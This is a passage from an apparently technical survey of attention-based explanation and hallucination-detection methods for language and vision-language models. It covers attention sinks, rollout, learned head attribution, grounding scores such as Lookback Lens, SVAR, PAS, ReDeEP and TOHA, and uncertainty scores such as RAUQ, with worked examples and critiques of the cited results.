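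Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call what remains "effective attention". On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective attention matched the raw weights less closely as the passages grew longer, and it did not show the peak of attention to the separator token that raw weights show in BERT's middle layers. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so statistics such as entropy can't be computed from it. Naim and Asher's "efficient attention" is meant to fix this by keeping the weights a probability distribution.

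A fair objection to the proof is that it counts alternative weights the head could not have computed from queries and keys, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to weights that no trained model would produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) excludes such weights, which can leave fewer alternatives than the formula suggests.

### Attention rollout

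Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to follow information through all the layers. It averages the heads in each layer into one attention map $A^{(l)}$. It then mixes that map half and half with the identity matrix $I$, because each token also keeps its own vector from the layer below, and multiplies the results:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)} \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

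Suppose a model with two layers processes "Lisbon is warm". In layer 1, "is" gives a weight of 0.8 to "Lisbon" and 0.2 to itself, and "warm" gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) to the three words. In layer 2, "warm" gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). After the mixing step, the direct share of "Lisbon" in layer 2 is 0.05. Rollout adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through "is" and 0.03 that "warm" received in layer 1, for a total of 0.24. Most of the influence of "Lisbon" is indirect, so the last attention map alone would not show it.

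The calculation depends on strong assumptions. It treats all heads as equally useful and all value vectors as equally long, fixes the share each token keeps at one half, and leaves out the feedforward layers. Like the raw weights, it can't show when a token counted against the output.

Adding up the attention to one position across layers, as some studies do, is worse because, as Brunner and colleagues point out, the position may hold a different mixture of words in each layer. They found that in BERT the original word usually remains the largest single contributor to its position, but its share shrinks in deeper layers.

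### Why attention sinks form

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to make models handle endless conversations. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes more and more memory as the text grows. One way to limit this is to keep only the most recent ones. They tested this with Llama-2-13B on a long book and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. It was still only 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, so having tokens in those positions mattered much more than what the tokens meant.

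Their explanation is that softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even if no earlier token matches the query. The first tokens suit this because nearly every later token can attend to them. Removing a sink does damage because softmax then redistributes its weight to the other tokens. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the content word's weight would rise from 0.2 to 1, and its contribution from 0.4 to 2.

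According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token has unusually short key and value vectors. It still gets a high attention score because its key points in much the same direction as the queries, but its value vector is so short that this attention adds little to the output. If the first token is a fixed marker that opens every text, it also carries no information about the text, because it can attend only to itself, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues point out in *BOS Summary* (2026).

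Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that training favours heads that do almost nothing because sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging makes them more alike. If two tokens have values of 0 and 10 and each moves halfway to their mean in every layer, the gap shrinks to about 0.01 after ten layers. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink with a short value vector leaves the other vectors nearly unchanged. This fits well with the softmax account, since softmax forces the head to put its weight somewhere and a sink makes that harmless.

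However, some sinks have an effect. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found that their detector relies most on sinks with long value vectors.

Gated attention gives a head another way to have almost no effect. The model computes a gate from the current token, with values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the head's output by it. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing whatever its attention weights are, so training is less likely to produce a sink. The weights alone also become less informative, because a head could put 0.9 of its weight on a source document and pass on almost none of the document's content. A monitor for a gated model should therefore take the gates into account.

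Xiao and colleagues tried a simpler change, adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that the weights can sum to less than 1. A small model they trained this way still depended partly on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 19.90 when they kept one of those tokens and 18.01 when they kept four.

### Sinks in sums and averages

Suppose an answer token gives 0.8 of its attention weight to the first token, 0.1 to the source document and 0.1 to the answer so far. The grounding score is 0.9 if the first token is counted as part of the source, 0.1 if it is left out, and 0.5 if it is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In tests by Binkowski and colleagues on Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest attention sink was almost always in the prompt, so any score that sums over the whole prompt is likely to include it.

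Entropy has a similar problem. If a sink has weight *s*, the entropy of the row is

$$H = -s \ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling. With *s* = 0.8, the spread of attention over the actual text counts for only a fifth of its value. Low entropy may mean that the head has picked out one relevant word, or that it is idle.

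Averaging attention weights over heads can hide a real change. In a layer of 32 heads, for example, 4 might each give the source a weight of 0.70, while the other 28, which mostly attend to a sink, each give it 0.01. The average is 0.096. If the 4 heads drop to 0.35 and the other 28 rise to 0.06, the average is still 0.096.

Rollout compounds the effect of attention sinks because it multiplies attention matrices across layers. If every token gives 0.8 of its attention weight to the first token in every layer, the share left for all other tokens is multiplied by 0.6 at each layer. After ten layers, the first token has 99.4% of the total, although it may carry no information about the text.

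Summed attention also favours sources with more tokens. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces answers back to passages, images and seconds of audio or video by adding up attention in the last third of the layers. On documents, its score had a correlation of 0.51 with the number of tokens in a source, while the measured effect of removing a source had a correlation of only 0.09 with that number. Dividing the score by the number of tokens overcorrected, changing its correlation to −0.60.

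### Learning which heads matter

Cohen-Wang and colleagues drop the assumption that all heads count equally. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a source *s*, such as a sentence of a document, by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head *h* in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients, they take 2,000 training examples and block a random half of the source tokens 32 times for each. Each time, they record how probable the model's original answer still is. They then fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with these probabilities. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once per model.

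AT2 was tested on news summaries and three question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the written reasoning of a third model. One test removed the five sources with the highest scores and measured how much less probable the answer became. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 did about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs of the model for every answer. It did consistently better than gradients or a plain average of attention, which did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Scoring an answer took less than half the time of one run of the model, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

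Yan and colleagues fitted head weights with the same training objective on newer models. To measure the gain, they hid the two top-ranked sources out of 15 passages and images and recorded how much more this lowered the answer's log-probability than hiding two at random. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the plain sum achieved 95% of leave-one-out's effect without the 16 extra runs per question that leave-one-out needs, so fitting could add little. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, the plain sum achieved about a quarter of the effect and the fitted version 96%. Four fifths of the fitted weight on that model lay outside the late layers that the plain sum used. Fitting also reduced the bias towards large sources, lowering the correlation between a source's score and its size from 0.51 to 0.08 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A plain sum can therefore work well on one model and fail on another, and only a deletion test shows which.

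*MultAttnAttrib* (2026), a preprint from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe Research, selects heads with fewer resources. It uses 90 questions with known evidence in a document's text, images or both. For each question, it swaps the evidence for material from another document and records how much each head's attention to that position falls. It then averages attention across the heads with the largest falls, uses the average to score stretches of text and images, and cites those above a threshold fitted on the same 90 questions. The preprint describes this selection as causal, but it measures how the swap changes attention, not how it changes the answer. The selected heads respond to evidence, but the answer may not depend on them.

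The selection is sparse. About 80% of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer than 2% scored above 0.6. On 608 test questions, the method found the evidence better than the same model did when asked to cite it. The table gives F1 scores. "Retrieval" means that a search tool first picked a few passages and images, and the prompted model then saw captions instead of images.

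| Location of evidence | Prompting, whole document | Prompting, retrieval | Attention, whole document | Attention, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.485 | 0.563 | 0.596 | 0.665 |
| Image | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.776 | 0.786 |
| Text and image | 0.493 | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.601 |

Processing a question took 2.2 seconds on average instead of 15.7, and peak memory fell from 78 to 63 gigabytes. The method had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, on images but a lower one on text, where GPT-5.4 with retrieval and captions reached 0.888. The preprint's claim that the method matches GPT-5.4 therefore holds only for images. All the questions come from 20 documents, so the results may not carry over to other collections.

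### Influence, support and prior knowledge

Jain and Wallace's standard was that attention weights should agree with the effect of deleting words. In language models, fitted combinations of weights now largely meet that standard for sentences and passages. The developer of a product that highlights source passages can therefore claim that those passages influenced the answer, provided they fitted the heads on the model the product uses and checked the result with deletions. Heat maps of raw or averaged weights still have all the problems above.

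Even fitted scores treat the effects of separate passages as additive. If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing while deleting both changes the answer, and a sum of separate scores can't represent this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note this limit, and also that a model attends to information relevant to any likely next word, including words it doesn't choose. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely, passages about dogs may score highly for an answer that says "cat".

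A passage can influence an answer without supporting it. Yan and colleagues compared rankings of sources with evidence that people had marked. On documents, the plain attention sum matched the marked evidence better (AUROC 0.83) than leave-one-out did (0.72), even though leave-one-out measures influence directly. A user who wants to verify an answer may therefore need a different score from a developer who wants to know what caused it.

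Finally, a model may have learned the passage's content in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested whether attribution scores, including those from deletion methods, can distinguish a model's use of the supplied text from its use of what it learned in training. On both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, every method tested had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. AT2 is trained to predict the effects of deletions, so it probably has the same limitation.

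## Measuring grounding: how much a model attends to its source

Attribution methods such as AT2 rank passages by their effect on an answer, but a monitor often needs only a single grounding score. These scores compare attention to the source with attention elsewhere, mostly to the words the model has already written. They are all based on the hypothesis that a model attends less to its source when it makes something up. Each score also requires its own assumption to treat attention as a measure of how much the model uses the source.

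### The lookback ratio

When a model is about to write its next token, each attention head has one row of weights over everything before that token. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, split this row into the context, meaning everything before the answer, and the answer so far. They then compare the average weight per token in the two parts:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}} \qquad A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{context}} \alpha_j \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{answer}} \alpha_j$$

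Here *N* is the number of context tokens and *n* is the number of answer tokens generated so far. The lookback ratio LR is near 1 if a head attends almost only to the context, and near 0 if it attends almost only to the answer.

Suppose 100 source tokens share 0.6 of the attention and 20 generated tokens share 0.4. The averages are 0.006 and 0.020, so the ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.020), or 0.23. Later in the same answer there are 80 generated tokens, and the shares are still 0.6 and 0.4. The average for the generated tokens is now 0.005, and the ratio has risen to 0.55. The head gives the source exactly as much attention as before. If *s* is the source's total share, then

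$$\frac{\text{LR}}{1 - \text{LR}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{n}{N}$$

so the ratio depends on the lengths of the answer and the source as well as on attention. With a source of 200 tokens instead of 100, the first ratio in the example would be 0.13.

Averaging keeps answer length from changing the ratio when a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. Such a head gets a ratio of 0.5 at any length, whereas the share of its attention on a 100-token source would fall from 0.83 to 0.56 as the answer grew from 20 to 80 tokens. But many heads attend unevenly. If a head puts most of its weight on an attention sink at the start of the prompt, its context share hardly changes as the answer grows, and its ratio rises with every word the model writes. Two words can therefore get different ratios only because one comes later. A classifier that uses these ratios can also learn a word's position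 in the answer, which may help it predict errors but carries no information about the source.

Binkowski and colleagues put the average attention to the answer in the numerator of the ratio, so a high value means less attention to the context. This makes no difference to a classifier fitted afterwards, but it would reverse the meaning of a fixed threshold, so anyone who reuses published code should check which average is in the numerator.

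### Detection and transfer with Lookback Lens

Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios, one per head. Lookback Lens averages each ratio over a stretch of the answer and passes the averages to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the source supports that stretch.

To get labelled data, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the parts that the source text didn't support. It labelled 50% of the summaries and 68% of the answers correct, and on a sample of 70 summaries its labels matched human judgement 97% of the time.

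The detector scored the text in two ways. In the easier one, it scored marked spans that were each entirely right or entirely wrong, but someone had to find those spans first. In the other, it scored windows of eight tokens, as it would have to in practice.

The table compares the AUROC of the ratios with that of two other kinds of detector. One is the same regression fitted to the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers. The other is an entailment model, which predicts whether the answer follows from the source. The large entailment model was trained on its own set of about 731,000 examples, so only the test task matters for it.

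| Text scored | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Hidden states, layer 28 | Entailment, same training data | Large entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | – | – |
| Marked spans | Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | – | – |
| Marked spans | Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.551 | 0.766 |
| Marked spans | Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.710 | 0.586 |
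| Windows | Questions | Questions | 0.871 | 0.973 | – | – |
| Windows | Summaries | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 | – | – |
| Windows | Questions | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 | 0.530 | 0.571 |
| Windows | Summaries | Questions | 0.660 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.618 |

On marked spans, the ratios and the hidden states perform about equally, each winning two comparisons. On windows, the hidden states do much better on the task they were trained on and worse on the other one, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The ratios transfer best on windows, but their AUROC of 0.66 is still weak. That is the performance to expect from a detector without marked spans or labels from the new task.

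The detector also transferred to a larger model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose 1,600 heads have no obvious match with the smaller model's 1,024. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear map that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. With the mapped ratios, the original classifier had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.81 on marked spans, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for classifiers trained on the 13B model itself.

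A higher ratio raises the predicted chance that the text is right for some heads and lowers it for others, so the fitted detector doesn't simply reward attention to the source. When Chuang and colleagues moved the detector from questions to summaries, it scored 0.754 with only the 100 most positive heads, 0.744 with only the 100 most negative, and 0.828 with the 100 that had the largest coefficients of either sign. They conjecture that the negative heads keep an answer consistent with itself and so should attend to the answer. Another possible reason for the negative coefficients is that the ratios of different heads are correlated, in which case the sign of a single coefficient means little.

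Reading the ratio as a measure of grounding assumes that attention weight on a context token reflects content taken from that token. This assumption is often false for attention sinks in the prompt. Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to choose between candidate continuations, which relies more on the assumption than raising an alarm does.

### SVAR: attention to an image

A vision-language model turns a picture into tokens and places them before the text. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses 576 image tokens. When such a model describes a picture, it sometimes names an object that isn't there. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, score each object word by its summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR:

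$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{–}18} = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{\ell h}(\text{image})$$

where $a_{\ell h}(\text{image})$ is the total weight that head *h* in layer $\ell$ gives to the image tokens as the model produces the word, and *H* is the number of heads in a layer. If the average head gave the image 0.3 of its attention in each of these 14 layers, SVAR would be 4.2. Unlike the lookback ratio, SVAR uses totals, so it falls as the text grows if attention spreads evenly.

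The choice of layers comes from results on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. When the model named an object that was in the image, its attention to the image stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26. Jiang and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which word that vector is closest to. The words for the image vectors mostly didn't match their part of the picture until layers 19 to 26, although attention to the image was already high in layers 5 to 18. Jiang and colleagues infer that the earlier layers carry visual information to the object word and the later ones interpret it. When the model named an object that wasn't in the image, it gave the image clearly less attention in layers 5 to 18.

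SVAR had an AUROC of 0.74 on 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words from descriptions of 2,000 photographs. This was about 0.09 better than internal confidence, an earlier score based on how strongly any image vector points to the object's name. SVAR's average precision was 0.88, but guessing would give 0.70 because Jiang and colleagues count the real objects as the positive class. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later reported AUROCs for SVAR from 0.63 to 0.86 over three models and three datasets.

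SVAR adds up attention over the whole image, so attention to any part of the picture counts as evidence for the object named. But in Jiang and colleagues' attention maps, when the model named an object that wasn't in the picture, different heads often attended to different objects that were. A word that draws on the wrong object can therefore score as high as one that draws on the right object.

Wen and colleagues test more directly whether a word depends on the image. They find the layer just before the largest shift in attention over the image, grey out the 30% of the picture with the most attention in that layer, and run the model again. If the word depended on that region, its probability should fall. Their detector combines this fall with the word's original probability and the size of the attention shifts, and reached an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.95. The method requires an extra run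 for every word checked and doesn't always beat simpler signals. With InternVL-2.5-4B on yes-or-no questions about objects, the entropy of the model's output probabilities did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81).

### PAS: attention to the words already written

*PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model attends to its own earlier words rather than to its source. For an object word, it divides the attention between the start marker, the image, the user's instruction and the words already generated, so that the four shares sum to 1. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is the share that goes to the generated words, averaged over the heads of the model's first layer. A high PAS is a warning that the object word may not be grounded in the image.

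They reason that a model sometimes predicts the next object from its own description rather than from the picture. After "a table with plates and", for example, "cups" is a likely continuation whatever the picture shows. To test this idea without using attention, they kept the preceding words the same and compared the model's prediction for the real picture with its average prediction over a set of other pictures, one for each kind of object. If the two are similar, the picture has contributed little. The best version of this test had an average AUROC of 0.82 over three models and two datasets, which supports the idea, but it needs up to 80 extra runs for every word. PAS reached 0.85 without any extra runs.

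SVAR averaged 0.80 in the same comparison. Nearly all of the difference between PAS and SVAR comes from one model, Shikra, where PAS was ahead by 0.12 to 0.13. On the other two models, PAS averaged 0.85 and SVAR 0.84, and SVAR was better on one of the four combinations of model and dataset.

The same sum works for any part of the input. Applied to the user's instruction, it shows whether a model still attends to what the user asked for. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues computed this share too, and in the first layer it detected missing objects almost exactly as well as PAS did:

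| First-layer attention to | Average AUROC over three models |
|---|---|
| Words already generated | 0.848 |
| Instruction | 0.847 |
| Start marker | 0.835 |
| Image | 0.821 |

The instruction was the same for every picture ("Please help me describe the image in detail"), so attention to it can hardly show whether an object is present. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues explain the result by noting that the attention shares add up to a fixed total, so a change in one must be offset by changes in others. This explanation doesn't identify which share carries the information.

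PAS is based on the assumption that a large share of attention on earlier words means the model relied on them instead of the picture. This is hard to accept because PAS uses the first layer, where a token's query reflects only that token and its position. No earlier layer has mixed in the rest of the text, so first-layer attention can't yet reflect a decision to ignore the picture. The share can easily depend on how many words the model has already written, an explanation that later tests examine.

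### ReDeEP: retrieved text against stored knowledge

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A model may still contradict a correct document because it has learned something different in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures both how far an answer follows the retrieved text and how much the model adds from its stored knowledge.

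The first measure, the external context score, uses attention only to pick tokens. For each answer token and each head, ReDeEP takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention weight, averages their last-layer vectors, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's last-layer vector. Sun and colleagues added this comparison because a head can attend to the right passage while the model loses the information afterwards, which their analysis suggests is the more common problem.

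The second measure, the parametric knowledge score, concerns the feedforward part of each layer, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to reside. ReDeEP applies the logit lens to a token's vector just before and just after this part, and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of word probabilities. A large change counts as a large contribution from stored knowledge. The warning score for an answer token *t* is then

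$$\alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P_\ell(t) - \beta \sum_{(\ell,h) \in C} E_{\ell h}(t)$$

where *P* is the parametric knowledge score in a selected set of layers *F*, *E* is the external context score in a selected set of heads *C*, and α and β are positive constants. The selected heads are ones that tend to copy the tokens they attend to. A second version works with chunks of text. It uses attention to pair each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the source, and a separate embedding model to compare them.

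On RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people marked the hallucinations, the better version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.75 with Llama-2-7B, 0.82 with Llama-2-13B and 0.75 with Llama-3-8B. These were small gains over the best competing methods, which reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71. On a second dataset, Dolly, the gains were 0.03 to 0.12. Most of the signal comes from the context score. In the token version on RAGTruth, that score alone gave 0.72, 0.80 and 0.73, and adding the stored-knowledge score raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. In the chunk version, adding it raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10.

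ReDeEP assumes that similar last-layer vectors mean the answer took its content from the selected tokens. But the vectors may be just as similar when the fact was already stored in the model, a problem that attribution scores share. ReDeEP also assumes that changes made by feedforward layers come from stored knowledge. Those layers also process what attention has just brought in from the document, so a large change could equally mean that the model is using the source. The settings are also a concern. Sun and colleagues attribute stored knowledge to the later layers, yet for Llama-3-8B the token version on RAGTruth sums over 30 of the model's 32 layers.

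### TOHA: distance from the prompt in a graph

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) treats an attention map as a network of tokens, in which the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them. Distances between prompt tokens are set to zero. The paper's method, TOHA, finds the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. An attention head's score is the total length of these links divided by the number of answer tokens, and a high score is a sign of possible hallucination.

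Suppose an answer has two tokens, A and B. A gives a weight of 0.7 to one prompt token. B gives at most 0.2 to any prompt token and 0.6 to A. TOHA finds the shortest set of links that connects both tokens to the prompt, where a link's length is 1 minus its attention weight. Here it links A to the prompt (0.3) and B to A (0.4), for a total of 0.7, or 0.35 per token. If A instead spreads its 0.7 evenly over seven prompt tokens, each of those links has a length of 0.9. The shortest set then links B to the prompt (0.8) and A to B (0.4), and the score rises to 0.6. A's total attention to the prompt is the same in both cases, so a lookback ratio would not change. TOHA thus assumes that a grounded word has one strong link to the source, or to another answer word that has one. This suits an answer that copies a name or a date better than a summary that condenses a paragraph.

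TOHA computes the score for every head on a small set of labelled answers, usually 100, and ranks the heads by how much higher they score on hallucinated answers than on the others. It then averages the scores of up to ten top-ranked heads. In Mistral-7B, the same four heads stood out on three different datasets.

The results fit the assumption. Over three to five models per dataset, AUROC was 0.77 to 0.96 on two sets of questions about a passage, 0.65 to 0.76 on questions with long answers, and 0.56 to 0.69 on two sets of summaries. Another explanation for the drop, from Bazarova and colleagues, is that a few wrong tokens have little effect in a long text. Accuracy also falls for one-word answers, where there is hardly any network to measure.

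Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which attend to the first token when they find nothing to copy. Bazarova and colleagues saw stronger attention to that token in hallucinated answers. This is puzzling because the first token belongs to the prompt, so a strong link to it is short and should lower the score. The method can still work if these heads attend even more sharply to the source when they find something to copy.

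Bazarova and colleagues also retested ReDeEP. With Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.68 on all of RAGTruth, below the 0.73 to 0.75 originally reported, and 0.54 and 0.52 on the question-answering and news-summary parts alone. Bazarova and colleagues developed a rival method, TOHA, but its AUROC also drops, from 0.70 overall to 0.65 and 0.56 on those parts. Either the dataset's third task is much easier, or the overall scores come partly from telling tasks with many errors from tasks with few, which wouldn't help a monitor that handles only one kind of task.

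### Grounding scores where there is no source

Lookback ratios did clearly worse than TOHA when Bazarova and colleagues used the same small selection of heads for both. On conversational questions with Llama-2-7B, for example, lookback ratios scored 0.76 and TOHA scored 0.90. The gap disappears when a classifier can use every head. Binkowski and colleagues fitted a classifier to each set of features on four models and seven datasets. TOHA's distances scored higher in 15 of the 28 comparisons and lookback ratios in 12, with one tie. The difference was never more than 0.03.

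Their datasets include trivia and school arithmetic, where the model gets a question but no document. The classifier based on lookback ratios still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87 on trivia and 0.82 to 0.84 on arithmetic, compared with only 0.77 to 0.78 on reading comprehension. A low ratio on a trivia question can't mean that the model neglected its source, so the classifier must be detecting something else that correlates with errors, such as the length of the answer or the difficulty of the question.

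Other attention patterns predict errors when a question comes without a source text, and these patterns differ between models. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) found that attention was more widely spread when Llama and Mistral models answered such questions wrongly. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens attended more to themselves when the answer was wrong.

To test whether a score measures grounding, a developer can rescore the same answers with the document replaced by an unrelated one of equal length. The new document doesn't support the answers, so a score that hardly changes is measuring something other than grounding.

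## Measuring uncertainty and concentration from attention maps

A grounding score needs a source document, so it can't be used when a model answers from memory. Researchers have therefore looked for more general signs of error in attention maps. Some use a few heads whose attention changes when the model is likely to be wrong. Others summarise how attention is distributed across each whole map, for instance by measuring how much of it falls on a few tokens.

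An alternative to both approaches that takes little compute is to use the probability the model gives to each token it writes. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low products, so researchers also use perplexity, which corrects for length. An attention-based score is useful only if it works better than these measures or adds information to them.

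### A drop in attention to the previous token

In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B what the king is holding in a portrait of Henry VII. The model's answer wrongly included a falcon. Most heads in layer 29 gave little weight to the previous token. Head 25 gave it a fairly large weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

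They then compared good and bad answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A few heads gave the previous token clearly more weight in the good answers. The difference disappeared when averaged over all the heads of a layer, and was close to zero for tokens more than two places back.

RAUQ, the uncertainty score they built on this pattern, has to find the right heads without labelled answers. In each layer $\ell$ it takes the head with the largest average weight on the previous token:

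$$h_\ell = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{\ell h}_{i,i-1}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and $a^{\ell h}_{i,i-1}$ is the attention weight from token *i* to the token before it. The rule assumes that the head with the most attention to the previous token is also the one whose attention drops at errors. RAUQ applies the rule to each answer separately, so the selected head can differ between answers.

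### How RAUQ combines attention with probability

After a model has invented a fact, it may be very sure of the next words, because they follow naturally from the invention. Their high probabilities then hide the earlier doubt. RAUQ therefore carries confidence forward from token to token:

$$c_1 = p_1 \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, $a_{i,i-1}$ comes from the selected head, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The uncertainty score for a layer is the average of $-\ln c_i$ over the answer. The final score is the largest of these values over a set of middle layers.

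Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and α is 0.2. If the second token attends to the first with a weight of 0.6, its confidence is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.59. If the third token attends to the second with the same weight, its confidence is 0.44. Lowering that last weight to 0.1 reduces the third token's confidence to 0.21 and raises the layer's uncertainty score from 0.48 to 0.73, even though the token probabilities are unchanged.

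Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α on a small sample with Llama-3.1-8B and kept it for all four models they tested. They set α to 0.2 for questions and translation and to 0 for summaries. When α is 0, the score ignores every token probability except the first and multiplies the weights together. The score then tends to rise with the number of tokens, so a summary can look uncertain merely because it is long.

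### RAUQ against token probability

The table shows AUROC for telling good outputs from bad ones, averaged over the four models (7 to 10 billion parameters). Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. LLM-Check, an older attention score, averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself.

| Score | Question answering | Summaries | Translation |
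|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| LLM-Check | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| RAUQ | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

On questions, RAUQ beats answer probability by only 0.01. Its clearest advantage is on summaries, though its AUROC there is still low. Much of that advantage comes from XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the advantage on summaries with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as up to half are discarded, starting with the most uncertain. Discarding at random gives 0 and the best possible order gives 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ had a PRR of 0.57 on XSum, against −0.07 for answer probability. On summaries of dialogues, however, answer probability had the higher PRR, 0.33 against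 0.27 for RAUQ.

Removing the attention weights lowered RAUQ's average PRR over twelve datasets with the same model from 0.40 to 0.27, and removing only the recurrence lowered it to 0.33. Because RAUQ needs only one weight per head at each token, it added 0.3% to the running time, while the methods that sample several answers added 425% to 820%. A team that already uses answer probability can therefore try RAUQ with almost no extra running time, though the gain on short questions is likely to be small. A later version of the paper, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, appeared at ICML 2026.

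### Divergence from uniform attention

A head can also signal uncertainty through how widely it spreads its attention. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each row of weights is from uniform attention, in which all *T* available tokens get the same weight. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution:

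$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_j \ln \frac{\alpha_j}{1/T} = \ln T - H$$

where *H* is the entropy of the row. In the "Lisbon is warm" example, the row for "warm" has an entropy of 0.83, so its divergence is 1.10 − 0.83 = 0.27. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of ln *T*. If that token is an attention sink, the number contains nothing but the length of the text.

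The method averages the divergence over the answer, separately for each head, and fits a logistic regression to labelled answers, with a lasso penalty that sets many of the coefficients to zero. The fitting is essential because a high divergence is ambiguous. Van Dijk expects attention to be nearly uniform when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, but also expects some errors to come with attention concentrated on misleading tokens. The regression uses the labels to determine whether high or low divergence is a warning sign for each head.

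Tests on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B gave these results:

| Dataset | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.89–0.91 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.84–0.85 |
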